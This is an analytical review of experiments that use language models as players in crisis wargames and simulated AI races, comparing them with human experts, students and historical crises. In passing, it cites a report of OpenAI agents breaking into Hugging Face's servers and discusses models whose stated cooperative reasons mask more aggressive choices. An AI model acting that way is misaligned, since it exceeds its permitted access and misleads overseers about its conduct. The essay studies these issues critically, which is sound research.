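In the National Security Institute's exercise, which adapted a scenario from the same Stanford wargaming programme, the human council was more aggressive than GPT-4, which is another reason not to generalise. The human council authorised lethal force, if necessary, to reach a stranded destroyer, ordered a cyber operation against Chinese forces and threatened to cut a major Chinese bank off from international payments. GPT-4 told the fleet to act only in self-defence and sanctioned only Chinese military commanders. As the National Security Institute acknowledges, the people playing China were not fully separated from the human council's discussions, and each council played only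 once. The result is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4, but it shows that a single comparison can easily give the opposite result.

### Simulated discussions and player backgrounds

*Human vs. Machine* also tested the models when they stated a team's decision without first writing a discussion. Adding a discussion made the choices more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, which means they were milder than the experts without a discussion. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as the discussion grew longer. Whether a model looks too hawkish or too mild can therefore depend on whether the prompt asks for a discussion.

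The conversations were poor imitations of real ones. Almost every character spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when they told the characters to reach agreement through discussion. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, and the researchers expect more capable models to improve further. In an AI race game, this harmony would remove the arguments between a commerce secretary who wants to sell chips and a defence secretary who wants to ban the sales.

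*Human vs. Machine* found that the simulated players' backgrounds made no detectable difference to the models' choices. The researchers changed the mix of ages, genders and professions, then described everyone on a team as either a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", and even the extreme descriptions had no statistically significant effect on any model. Snow Globe's hawk and dove personas did have an effect, perhaps because each applied to a single leader, whereas in *Human vs. Machine* one model wrote all six parts and then summed up the team's view. The paper suggests that a separately trained model for each player might help, though it would cost much more. Until someone tests this, a designer shouldn't assume that detailed biographies of a president's advisers will affect what the simulated president does.

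The president's instructions did affect the models' choices. Adding the three priorities to the prompt made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. It made GPT-4 choose each of two options for holding fire 24 percentage points less often. The models may have given more weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list.

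### Student teams in four crises

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested newer models against students in American MBA programmes. The four simulations covered the Middle East, tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan, a dispute over the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one actor, such as Qatar, Japan or the American Red Cross. In each round, the group chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options. The wildfire simulation had one round, and the others had two.

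The models received the same briefings and options. The researchers then counted how often each model chose exactly the same action as the students, which is a measure of action match:

| Player | Agreement with students in round one (63 decisions) | In round two (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
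| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |
| Random choice | 17–33% | 17–33% |

The last row gives the calculated rate at which random choice would match the students, which is one third with three options and one sixth with six. In round one, the top four models were well above this range, so they had captured something about how the students played. Grok did no better than random choice might have.

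The first-round choices for the United States in the Taiwan crisis show that exact agreement is a harsh measure. The students sanctioned members of the Chinese Communist Party, sent a ship through the Taiwan Strait to assert freedom of navigation, and proposed a summit. Gemini also sent the ship, but it cut semiconductor exports to China by 10% and arranged a phone call instead of a summit. It therefore scored one out of three, although its overall approach was much like the students'. Grok cut the same exports by 50%, which counted as no worse a mismatch than Gemini's 10% cut.

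### What round two shows

By round two, no model clearly beat random choice. If each decision had four options, a random player would match the students on about 11 of the 45 decisions, and usually on between 6 and 17. Gemini and ChatGPT, the best models, matched them on 15, and Mistral, the worst, on 7. If there were usually five options, a random player would rarely match them on more than 14, so Gemini and ChatGPT might have been slightly better than chance.

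Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex. Their experiment doesn't test this possibility well, because the students knew more than the models did when round two began. The students learned and discussed the results of round one before choosing again. According to the prompt printed in the study's appendix, a model had to choose its actions for both rounds in a single answer, without learning the results of the first. This difference in information would probably increase disagreement between students and models even if they updated their strategies in the same way.

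The mix of scenarios also changed between rounds. The wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, supplied 18 of the decisions in round one and none in round two. If Gemini matched the students on 14 of those 18, for example, its round-one agreement in the other three simulations was only 44%, and its later fall was smaller than it appears in the table.

The study's results on severity raise a similar problem. Both students and models chose more severe actions in round two, but the models couldn't have been responding to a worsening crisis, because they hadn't seen one. They may have expected the story to get worse, or the second set of options may have been more severe. A severe action also isn't always an escalation. On the American menu for the Taiwan crisis, the most severe political action is to lift all trade restrictions and tariffs on Chinese goods, which is a concession.

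Round two therefore shows that these models could not reproduce the students' later choices without being told what had happened in between. To test whether models and people adapt differently, researchers would need to give a model the results of round one and then ask for its next moves. In a simulated AI race, they would tell the model playing Beijing how Washington had responded to its last offer.

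### Cooperative reasons and hawkish moves

The models also had to explain their choices, and Solopova and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into 11 types. The most common main reason for every model was strategic stability and de-escalation, at 34% to 38% of explanations. The researchers conclude that all six models reason in a cooperative, risk-averse way and seldom in terms of defeating an adversary. This is hard to reconcile with Payne's nuclear tournament, where models from three of the same developers reached the level of a nuclear strike on most of the sides they played.

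Part of the contrast comes from how the study labels explanations. Its stability category includes deterrence, signals to adversaries and the balance of power, so it covers an explanation that a naval exercise will deter Beijing. One of the study's tables lists the category under strategy and deterrence, not cooperation. Stability and economic reasons together make up at least half of the main reasons, so the models may have sounded less peaceful than the conclusion suggests. The study also doesn't compare the models' explanations with those of the students, who may have talked about stability just as much.

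A model's stated reasons can also be milder than its choices. Claude, Mistral and Qwen emphasized sanctions and supply-chain measures more than the students did, but explained themselves in the same cooperative language. The prompt asked for each action before its explanation, so the models were justifying choices they had already written down, whereas Payne's players reasoned before they acted.

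The list of options probably matters too, since the models could not recommend a nuclear strike unless it was on the list. The American security options in the Taiwan crisis ranged from peacetime activities to military operations against China. But offering more extreme options doesn't necessarily produce extreme moves. The National Security Institute gave its councils a list that included tactical and strategic nuclear strikes, and GPT-4 still relied mainly on diplomacy.

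The setting seems the most likely explanation for the rest of the contrast. In the student simulations, the prompt told the model to act as a think-tank analyst and decide for every country at once, so it had no opponent to outguess. There was also no winner. Payne's players each had a rival to beat, and League and Dawson's game turned nuclear once Red had an assigned goal.

Researchers could check this by running the student scenarios with a separate model leading each country, both with and without a declared winner. If the moves became more hawkish but the explanations stayed the same, researchers could not safely judge a model player by what it writes about its intentions.

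### How much human play is worth as a yardstick

Human players are the right standard for a model meant to replace them. A think tank that normally invites 30 experts needs to know whether a model would have led it to the same conclusions. Human players are a weaker standard for judging how well a model predicts governments, partly because of who the players are.

The experts in *Human vs. Machine* came from universities, the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other parts of government, and their views leaned American. The MBA students had a short presentation and some reading about the countries they would play. In the National Security Institute's game, Americans played China, and the organisers acknowledge that they may have projected their own thinking onto Beijing. There are hardly any experts on AI races in the usual sense, because no official has ever had to respond to a rival's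 AGI.

People also behave differently in games than in real crises. A player who orders a blockade doesn't have to face the families of dead sailors or the next election, so some may attack out of curiosity. Others may hold back because their colleagues are watching. Still, human players seem to have some real reluctance to escalate. According to *Human vs. Machine*, early attempts by the US military to replace them with computer models led to more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons.

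The human samples are also small. The 214 experts made their decisions in teams, so they provide only 48 sets of choices, which the researchers divided among several versions of the scenario. The National Security Institute had one human team. Solopova and colleagues compared each model decision with one student answer.

With only one human answer, we can't tell how much agreement to expect. If a second group of students had played every actor and agreed with the first group on 55% of its choices, Gemini's 54% in round one would be almost as good as a human replacement's. If the second group had agreed on 90%, Gemini would be a poor stand-in. Researchers could estimate how much humans agree with each other by running each game with two human groups. With as many teams as *Human vs. Machine* had, they could also split the teams randomly into two halves and count how many of the 21 actions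 differed between them. A model that differs from people no more than the halves differ from each other has done as well as this kind of test can measure.

### Cohen's objection

Some critics would reject model players even if they passed such a test. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever play a matrix game, in which players argue about what their moves would achieve, as well as a professional does. Cohen says good wargames investigate how people reach decisions more than who wins. People bring grudges against the facilitator and preferences for certain players, which Cohen thinks help a game resemble decision-making in real conflicts. Cohen argues that even a model that mirrored human actions and reasoning would not capture how weird people are.

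Cohen's most interesting example is forgetting. Even a well-informed official knows far less than a language model, and nobody has a good account of what people forget or how accurately they remember the rest. This could matter because what players remember can affect what they do. In the National Security Institute exercise, the human council got the idea of escorting merchant ships through the Chinese blockade from its players' memories of the "Tanker War" between the United States and Iran in the 1980s. GPT-4's training data almost certainly covered that conflict, but the model never proposed using the navy in this way.

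Other evidence supports Cohen. The simulated advisers in *Human vs. Machine* hardly disagreed, whatever their personalities. In the simplified AI race, Claude Opus 5's play fell into only two of the eleven patterns people showed. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists "role collapse" and "failure of strategic imagination" among the ways wargames with language models go wrong.

Cohen's worry about secrecy is less convincing. Cohen doubts that a model can be trusted to keep a game's discussions confidential, citing OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers. But an organiser can run a model offline and delete the records afterwards, and there are no equivalent safeguards for human players.

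The best reply to the main objection is that researchers can test whether models make unusual moves. They could collect the moves that only one or two of 48 human teams made, then check whether a model ever makes them in a thousand games. Human games are also a poor way to find rare behaviour. If 2% of teams would do something strange, 48 teams give only a 62% chance of seeing it at least once, and four teams give an 8% chance. A model that did it 2% of the time would do it about 20 times in a thousand games.

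Human players may also have the wrong quirks for their roles. We can't learn about Xi Jinping's grudges from a retired colonel's grudge against the facilitator, and an analyst forgets different parts of the 1980s than the president does. Human players can show how irritation and forgetfulness affect decisions in general, but they can't reproduce the particular quirks of the leaders they play.

This reply answers Cohen's "ever", but it depends on models that vary as much as people do, and the models that researchers have compared with people so far mostly don't. This lack of variation matters more when simulating an AI race than when simulating millions of shoppers, whose quirks largely cancel out. A few heads of government and company executives could decide how a race goes, and one of them acting strangely could change the result.

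## Comparison with historical crises

Researchers can put model players into a past crisis, such as July 1914 or October 1962, and compare their moves with what leaders did. A game between experts can't provide this comparison because it doesn't show what a president would do. But the models' training data includes accounts of both crises, so their moves may simply reproduce what happened. Political scientists faced a milder version of this problem in 1961, when they used students as players.

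### Students play July 1914

*An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes two trial runs funded by the US Navy at Northwestern University. Students made decisions for five countries in the Inter-Nation Simulation, a game that combined human decisions with calculated consequences. The materials included an international history, statements of each country's policies, personality sketches and diplomatic messages from 1914 with identifying details masked. The game had no geography, so students could not recognise the countries from a map.

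The Hermanns chose which leaders to include partly by how much influence they had. For France, they picked Philippe Berthelot, a foreign ministry official who largely ran policy while the president and premier were away in Russia. They also considered surviving records, and chose Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, because more material existed about him than about his colleagues.

To find out whether the disguise had worked, the researchers gave players a list of historical situations and asked how much the game resembled each one. They later criticised their own question. Most players ticked several events, so a player who ticked 1914 may have thought the game resembled Hitler's ultimatum to Poland just as much. The list itself may have made players think of the First World War, and the researchers didn't ask when players had noticed the resemblance. In one run, a messenger seems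 to have suggested it to several players near the end.

Hermann and Hermann warn that two runs can illustrate a way of evaluating simulations but can't validate a simulation. Their check for whether participants recognised the case is still worth copying, because a language model is far more likely than a student to recognise it.

### WarAgent

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the students with language models. It simulates the First World War, the Second World War and China's Warring States period. The models are now three years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later projects can learn from the method.

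A model player leads each country. Each country's profile covers leadership, military capability, resources, historical background, key policy and public morale. Countries can mobilise, declare war, send messages, and make or betray alliances and non-intervention treaties. A second model, called a secretary, checks each plan for basic logic. For example, it stops a country from accepting an alliance that nobody has offered.

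The researchers only thinly disguised the countries and events. Britain became "Country B" and Germany "Country G", while the United States kept its name. The murdered archduke became a murdered king, and Alsace-Lorraine became "two iron mines". Britain's profile still described a small island with large colonies and a navy bigger than the next two navies combined.

Hua and colleagues simulated each war seven times with each model and compared the situation after six rounds with Wikipedia. For declarations of war and mobilisation, they divided the number of items on both the simulated and historical lists by the number on at least one of them. A run that produced four of the five historical declarations and one that never happened would score 4/6, or 67%. For alliances, they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing a country's simulated bloc reduces uncertainty about its real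 one.

The table gives their scores for the First World War. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical program that mobilises every country and does nothing else.

| Player | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.8 | 54.6 | 92.1 |
| Claude 2 | 60.7 | 16.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3 | 7.8 | 78.1 |
| Mobilise everyone, do nothing else | 97.4 | 0 | 87.5 |

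The program does well on mobilisation because seven of the eight countries mobilised historically. Its alliance score comes from a flaw in the measure. The historical answer divides the eight countries into groups of four, three and one, and the highest possible mutual information with those groups is 0.974. All three models scored exactly 100 times that when the researchers told them to copy history, so the alliance score is almost certainly mutual information multiplied by 100. But this formula doesn't penalise a simulation for splitting up real allies. A simulation with no alliances gets the maximum score, because each "bloc" contains a single country and therefore identifies that country's historical side.

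The declarations of war are more informative, and GPT-4 clearly did best on them. In all seven runs, Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia and Russia, and Germany went to war with Russia. France and Germany fought in five runs. Britain and Germany fought in only one, but this didn't hurt GPT-4's score, because the researchers' list omits Britain's declaration of war on Germany on 4 August 1914, the last day they cover. A run that included this declaration would have lost points even though it was historically correct.

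### Changing what happened in 1914

Hua and colleagues also gave GPT-4 different opening events, with three runs of each:

| Opening event | Runs that led to war |
|---|---|
| The assassination | 7 of 7 |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia fight over a strait, with hundreds dead | 2 of 3 |
| A British ship sinks in a clash with Germany, killing ten | 1 of 3 |
| "Today is sunny, and nothing special happened" | 0 of 3 |

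Even on the sunny day, the two historical alliances formed and every country mobilised. Hua and colleagues conclude that a major war was inevitable because some minor incident would eventually set it off. That conclusion goes well beyond what three short runs without a war can show. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the assassination and the sunny day (the odds are 1 in 120), but it could explain the results for the other two events.

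Changes to the country profiles gave a more useful result. Cutting Germany's army and navy to about a third of their size and tripling France's produced no clear change in how either country went to war, and similar changes to population and wealth made no obvious difference. But when the researchers deleted the history of Franco-German hostility, the two countries no longer fought each other directly. When they described the American public as patriotic and confident, the United States asked Britain and France for alliances in the first round of all three runs.

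GPT-4 thus responded to descriptions of motives but hardly at all to military strength. If a newer model does the same, telling a simulated government that it has a third of its rival's chips may not affect how it plays. A designer could test this with little effort before running an AI race wargame.

The general instructions also affected whether and when war broke out. By default, the researchers described a virtual war game and asked players to improve their country's chances of winning and surviving. War broke out in the first round when the instructions encouraged aggression, but nobody declared war in ten rounds when they advised caution. The prompt may therefore explain the outbreak of war in every standard run as much as the historical conditions of 1914 do.

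### The Cuban missile crisis, on request

*From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs social simulations the way a studio makes a film. A "screenwriter" model turns a request into an experiment, "director" models review it, and the system then creates the actors. One test simulated 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis, with the United States and the Soviet Union as the two players.

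The researchers compared the players' decisions with a list of what the two governments did. Sentence-BERT, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and measures how close they are, gave a similarity of 53.5, and GPT-5 mini gave 72.5. The simulation ended peacefully with relations still tense, as the real crisis did.

They then forced the simulated Kennedy to take a hard line throughout. Small clashes broke out on 23 and 24 October, and the crisis ended in a limited conflict between the nuclear superpowers. That run still scored 50.9 and 66.3, a drop of less than three points on one measure and about six on the other.

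Text similarity is a poor way to score a crisis because accounts of the same subject resemble each other even when their outcomes differ. "Kennedy orders a blockade" and "Kennedy rejects a blockade" differ by one word. GPT-5 mini should be able to tell them apart, but its scores have the same problem. When the researchers removed the players' specialist knowledge and simulated emotions, without imposing a hard line, GPT-5 mini scored the result 63.2. It therefore rated the version that ended in fighting as closer to history.

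The match is also circular. The original request was "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis", and a revised version asked for the first set of runs to follow events as accurately as possible. The researchers kept adjusting the request based on the results. The published procedure injects a "Correction Event" to bring back any run that strays from the storyline. Without the director's oversight of the script, the similarity score fell from 72.5 to 51.4.

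If a simulated Khrushchev withdraws the missiles because the simulation follows the historical script, the result isn't a prediction, and it tells us little about whether the model can reproduce the reasoning behind Soviet decisions. Such a simulation could still be useful in a classroom.

### How hindsight gets into the game

Even without a script, a model might reproduce the course of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis because its training text describes Kennedy's decision and the Soviet reaction many times. Kennedy's advisers argued for days about whether to bomb the missile sites or blockade Cuba, without knowing how Moscow would react.

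Hindsight leakage can happen without the model ever naming the crisis. Suppose the prompt describes two superpowers, a young president and missiles on a nearby island. In the model's training text, a blockade usually follows these details, so the model becomes more likely to choose one. It can then write a sensible justification in the president's voice, which looks like deliberation. The blockade is added to the game record, so the next prompt resembles 1962 even more closely, and the Soviet player, which may be a copy of the same model, becomes more likely to back down. After a few turns, the players have reproduced the crisis from their training text, and the researcher records a close match with history.

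Hindsight also removes much of the danger that made the decision hard. A president who knows Khrushchev will withdraw takes little risk by ordering a blockade. The model may also use facts that Americans learned only decades later, such as the presence of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba.

Hua and colleagues tried to separate memory from reasoning. In one test, they restored the real country names and told the models to follow the historical record. The runs quickly became almost identical across all three models. The runs with disguised names varied more and included treaties that never existed.

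This shows that the models weren't only reciting history in the disguised runs, but the researchers had changed both the names and the instructions, so the test can't separate their effects. A model that partly remembered 1914 might also produce the main alliances and invent the rest. A low score doesn't rule out memory either. The models that copied history scored only 13% to 19% on declarations of war, because they declared nearly all of the conflict's wars at once.

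In the other test, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 108 invented examples in which the First World War never happened. The game still ended in a world war, which they take as a sign that the model wasn't relying on memory. But 108 examples can't replace everything about 1914 in a model's training data. GPT-4 would also have been a better subject, because GPT-3.5 had matched history so badly that there was little visible memory to remove.

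### One history per crisis

An accurate simulation could still look wrong, because each crisis happened only once. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. If that was right, an accurate simulation should end in war in about a third to a half of its runs. A researcher who scores each run against history would mark all of those runs as errors and prefer a simulation that always ended peacefully.

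The choice of crises makes this worse. All three of WarAgent's cases became major wars, so a program that always started a war would have got the main outcome right every time. A better test would include crises between the same powers that ended without war. In 1911, for example, Germany alarmed France and Britain by sending a gunboat to Morocco, but the crisis ended in a negotiated settlement. WarAgent's country profiles would need few changes for 1911, and a good simulation should produce far fewer wars for that year than for 1914.

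Researchers tend to choose famous crises because the records are good, but models have learned the most about these crises. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, call the war "by far the most studied interstate war in history". They note that governments published selected documents from their archives, which politicised the early debate about who was to blame. A model that reproduces what was written about 1914 may therefore reproduce what each government wanted people to believe.

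Results can be unstable even when a game is based on a well-documented crisis. Hermann and Hermann report that one of their statistical comparisons was significant for the five countries in their game but not in a similar test that added Serbia.

### Keeping the answer out

Researchers can make a disguise stronger than WarAgent's by changing the century, the technology and the number of countries as well as the names. They can then test it with an improved version of the Hermanns' questionnaire. After the game, they would show the briefing to a fresh copy of the model and ask, without providing a list, whether it resembles any real event. The disguise has failed if the model answers "Cuba, 1962". But the check can't show that a disguise worked, because memory could still be affecting the model's moves even if it names no event.

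It is more revealing to alter a fact that should change the decision. If the island in the prompt already has enough missiles and supplies for a year, a blockade would achieve little, and a model that still orders one is probably recalling the historical decision. Nobody knows what the real Kennedy would have done in the altered crisis, so such cases can expose recall but can't measure accuracy.

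Using obscure crises would reduce the problem but not remove it. Political scientists have catalogued several hundred international crises since 1918, and models have probably read very little about most of them. Including these crises would also correct the bias towards disasters. But a crisis that few people wrote about usually has a thin record, so the researcher may not know what the leaders were told or which options they rejected. If the model's decisions differed from the leaders', the cause could be an inaccurate or incomplete briefing. Neither WarAgent nor *From Script to Stage* tested such a case.

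A model trained only on text from before July 1914 couldn't have learned about the war. In principle, this is the neatest solution for old crises, but it is hard to carry out. Much less text survives from before 1914 than from the internet age, so the model would be weaker. Later text could get into the training data, because old books often come with modern introductions and scanned documents can have the wrong date. Researchers would also have to teach the model to follow instructions without using examples that mention later events. Hua and colleagues' invented history is no substitute, because it adds false information without removing what the model has learned about real events.

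The remaining option is to test a model on events that happened after its training data ended. Researchers can then use a current model without disguising the events, as long as it can't search the web. Forecasting contests work in much the same way, since nobody knows the answers when the questions open.

### What good forecasting shows

Models now forecast very well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the gap was 20 points.

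The tie is good evidence that models can judge what is likely to happen without having read the outcome, but it doesn't show that they can play a role. A forecaster might say that Beijing has an 80% chance of answering new American chip controls with controls of its own. A model playing Beijing has to decide whether to do it. If it always picks the response it considers more likely, it will retaliate in every game, even though it forecast only an 80% chance of retaliation.

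A designer could fix this by drawing the move at random, using the forecast's probabilities. This would probably work best on the first turn, when the game still resembles the real world. By the fifth turn, the model may be forecasting Beijing's response to an offer the United States never made in reality, and no forecasting contest can test whether that forecast is right.

A theory can also forecast accurately without giving much insight into why things happen, as Hermann, Phillips and Thorson (1973) point out in *Theories and Forecasting in International Relations*. Their example is someone who correctly predicts a football result. Unless we know how he reached his prediction, we can't tell how far to trust him next week. A language model's assumptions are at least as hard to inspect as his. It might predict that two labs will sign a safety agreement because similar announcements are common,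 but be unable to identify what would make either lab break it.

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on its use. Hermann and colleagues accept a modest fit for a general theory of how rival alliances interact. They want far more precision from an estimate of how many missile launchers a country could build in secret, if a government will rely on that estimate to sign a treaty. A simulation used to advise a government on whether a rival would cheat on an AI pause also needs this higher precision.

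### A test with the cryptography statement

No AI race has finished, but companies and governments are already making decisions that a race game would include. They made some of these decisions after current models' training data ended.

One such decision came on 5 December 2026. *The New York Times* had reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their reply, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

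To turn this into a test, researchers would take a model whose training data ended before the story broke and cut off its web access. They would ask it about a few events from the preceding weeks to check that it didn't know them. Someone who hadn't read the statement would write the briefing, using only material published before it. An author who had read the statement might stress the facts that turned out to matter and so give away the answer.

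The model would then play each company a few hundred times and write its response in its own words. Raters would check each response for a fixed list of actions. The percentages in this example are invented:

| Action | Did the companies do it? | Share of simulated runs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a pause in the research | No | 40% | 0.16 |
| Restrict access to the findings | Yes | 90% | 0.01 |
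| Add safeguards against misuse | Yes | 80% | 0.04 |
| Respond jointly with the rival company | Yes | 10% | 0.81 |

The squared error is the square of the difference between the share of runs in which an action occurred and what happened in history (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). The average here is 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 that guessing 50% for every action would score. The model's most common answer was right on three of the four actions, but its runs almost never had two rivals acting together, which would be a serious weakness in a race game.

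An uninformed guess is a low bar, so the researchers should also compare the model with people who made predictions before the statement came out. If nobody made any, it is too late to collect them for this case. The researchers could also ask the same model for a forecast without giving it a role. If the forecast is accurate and the role-play isn't, the model can predict how AI companies behave, but its role-play doesn't reflect this.

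One statement isn't enough to validate a player, because the four actions are related and the companies could easily have decided differently. Researchers would need dozens of episodes, such as responses to export controls, security breaches and requests to delay a release. They should also choose which actions to score before they know what happened, which is no longer possible here. Even then, they would be testing only public behaviour. A company might announce no pause but quietly move its cryptographers to other work, and a model that correctly predicted this would lose points.

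## What repeated model-run games can be used for

Several wargamers and strategists want to use the results of repeated model-run games to advise governments, and others want to prevent this. Which side is right depends partly on what the extra runs add.

### What more runs buy

Suppose that in a real AI race, the country in second place would sabotage the leading lab 10% of the time, but that model players do it in 40% of games. After 20 runs, researchers would estimate the rate at about 40%, plus or minus 21 percentage points. After 2,000 runs, they would estimate it at about 40%, plus or minus 2. The formula is:

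margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the simulator's rate and n is the number of runs. Extra runs make the estimate of p more precise, but they can't reduce the difference between p and the true rate, because the formula doesn't include the true rate.

The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the random error and the bias. The bias is 30 points in both cases. The random error (the standard error, about half the margin) is 11 points for 20 runs and 1 point for 2,000, so the typical errors are 32 and 30 points. A hundred times as many runs therefore reduce the typical error by only 2 points. A single game with perfectly realistic players would also have a typical error of 30 points, even though the estimate from it could only be 0% or 100%.

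League and Dawson compare this bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes every weighing of the same steak wrong by the same amount. They recommend running different models and prompts, which can at least show that there is a bias. If five models sabotage the leader in 15%, 25%, 40%, 55% and 70% of games, the choice of model clearly matters more than the margin of error on any one figure. Agreement between the models would be less informative, because they learned from much the same text and may share a bias.

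Extra runs are more useful for studying rare outcomes, which a few dozen games could easily miss. Researchers can read the games in which one occurs and see what led up to it.

### Comparing two versions of a game

More runs also help researchers compare policies. Suppose the designers add a hotline between the two leaders, and sabotage falls from 40% of simulated games to 20%. With 20 games of each version, the margin of error on that 20-point drop is 28 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 games of each, the margin is 4 points.

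The real rate of sabotage can't fall by 20 points, because it is only 10% without the hotline. If the hotline also halves sabotage in reality, the rate drops to 5%. The simulation can't show whether the real rate would halve, so it can't reliably estimate the size of the effect.

Predicting the direction of the hotline's effect requires a weaker assumption, that the hotline pushes model players and real leaders the same way. Even that could be false, because a model might hold back when the word "hotline" suggests that cooperation is expected, while a real leader might use the line to make threats.

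Medical researchers have checked simulated comparisons against people. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compared a model trained on simulated patients with the same model without that training, in automated tests and in live conversations with clinicians playing patients. It concludes that simulated evaluation can rank models and stress-test them, but can't estimate how much they differ or identify the cases where one does better. The same limits probably apply when simulated games are used to rank policies, though psychiatric interviews are very different from AI races.

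A comparison's findings can also go out of date when the models change. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) put three model players in a simple game and changed only the rule that determines who bears the consequences of a failure, so a change in behaviour can be attributed to the rule. But the findings cover only the seven model versions tested, and the paper calls for recertification when models change. A result about hotlines would likewise need retesting after each model update.

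### How people use models in wargames now

*Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 papers from 2020 to 2025. It covers only studies in which AI acted as a player or an adjudicator, and excludes games with a single move. It is unrelated to Payne's blog post of the same name.

The review sorts games by whether players can invent their own moves and whether the adjudicator can invent outcomes. Chess and the simplified race between Safe and Unsafe development allow neither, while Intelligence Rising allows both. Fixed games are the easiest to run in bulk and to score, but they leave out much of the negotiation and ambiguity that people hold wargames to study. Research has moved sharply towards open games since language models arrived, but the review found no standard way to evaluate players in them.

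According to the review, models are more useful in strategic games than in tactical ones, where the players' own experience often matters more than the result. The review also suggests that businesses could use models to play competitors, customers or regulators, which is close to what a lab would want from an AI race game.

Cohen knows of very few professional wargames, other than experiments, that have used models as independent players. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that a few of the college's seminars kept people as the players and used models to speed up adjudication, because strict rules had taken up too much of the students' attention.

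### ChatGPT plays Russia

One of the experiments Cohen has in mind might resemble the Arctic wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0, now an old model, played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The game simulated a military crisis, so it is only indirect evidence about AI races.

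At the start, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, with a naval escort. Both sides made opening moves and then responded to each other over four more turns. The NATO players had 30 minutes a turn to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing, although countries could still act alone.

The prompt gave each Russian institution a weight, with the largest for Putin's regime. It also included a penalty for escalation, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

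When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable undersea operations. Some NATO players wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then judged the model's play. Wolfe reports their comments but no scores. They recognised its mix of legal claims, deniable operations and pressure short of war as Russian, but many found the model too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, never reacted out of proportion and never approached another leader privately. Its Russia also had no supply problems, corruption or garbled reports. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which served no obvious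 Russian aim.

The model also got facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a 1974 maritime safety convention, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. Wolfe counts the invented zone as a success in one place, because it forced NATO to debate how to answer a baseless claim, and as an error in another. Governments make baseless legal claims on purpose, so it matters whether the model made this one deliberately or got the treaty wrong. Its short explanations don't settle which it was, because they mostly described what each move achieved.

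Participants also noticed that Russia seemed to escalate steadily whatever NATO did. This would be a serious fault in a game used to compare policies, because every NATO policy would look equally useless if Russia ignored NATO's choices. Researchers could easily test for this by replaying one turn a hundred times with NATO backing down and a hundred times with NATO sending a fleet, then comparing Russia's responses.

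Wolfe attributes much of the model's caution to the prompt, which penalised escalation and gave no profile of Putin's personality. Payne's game rewarded the more extreme move and produced far more nuclear threats, which fits the view that rules drive escalation. But the institute played its game only once, with one model. Wolfe also says the model created the sort of dilemmas a human team would, although no human team played Russia for comparison.

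### Matlin and Riedl's demand for a safety case

Language models in a wargame can determine both what an actor tries to do and what happens next. Matlin and Riedl argue that this makes open-ended games too dangerous to inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. They name five ways such games can fail, and the table gives a possible AI race example of each.

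| Failure mode | How it might look in an AI race |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials who already want to ban chip exports present the ban as the finding of 2,000 simulations |
| Adjudication opacity | A model rules that Chinese spies have stolen an American lab's best system, and nobody can work out why the theft succeeded |
| Role collapse | The models playing Beijing, Washington and the lab all start to reason like the same helpful adviser |
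| Escalation-through-adjudication | Both governments send inspectors, but the adjudicator writes that a guard shot one, and both governments then mobilise |
| Failure of strategic imagination | Beijing either races or signs a treaty in every run, and never tries to ruin the leader's business by giving away a rival system |

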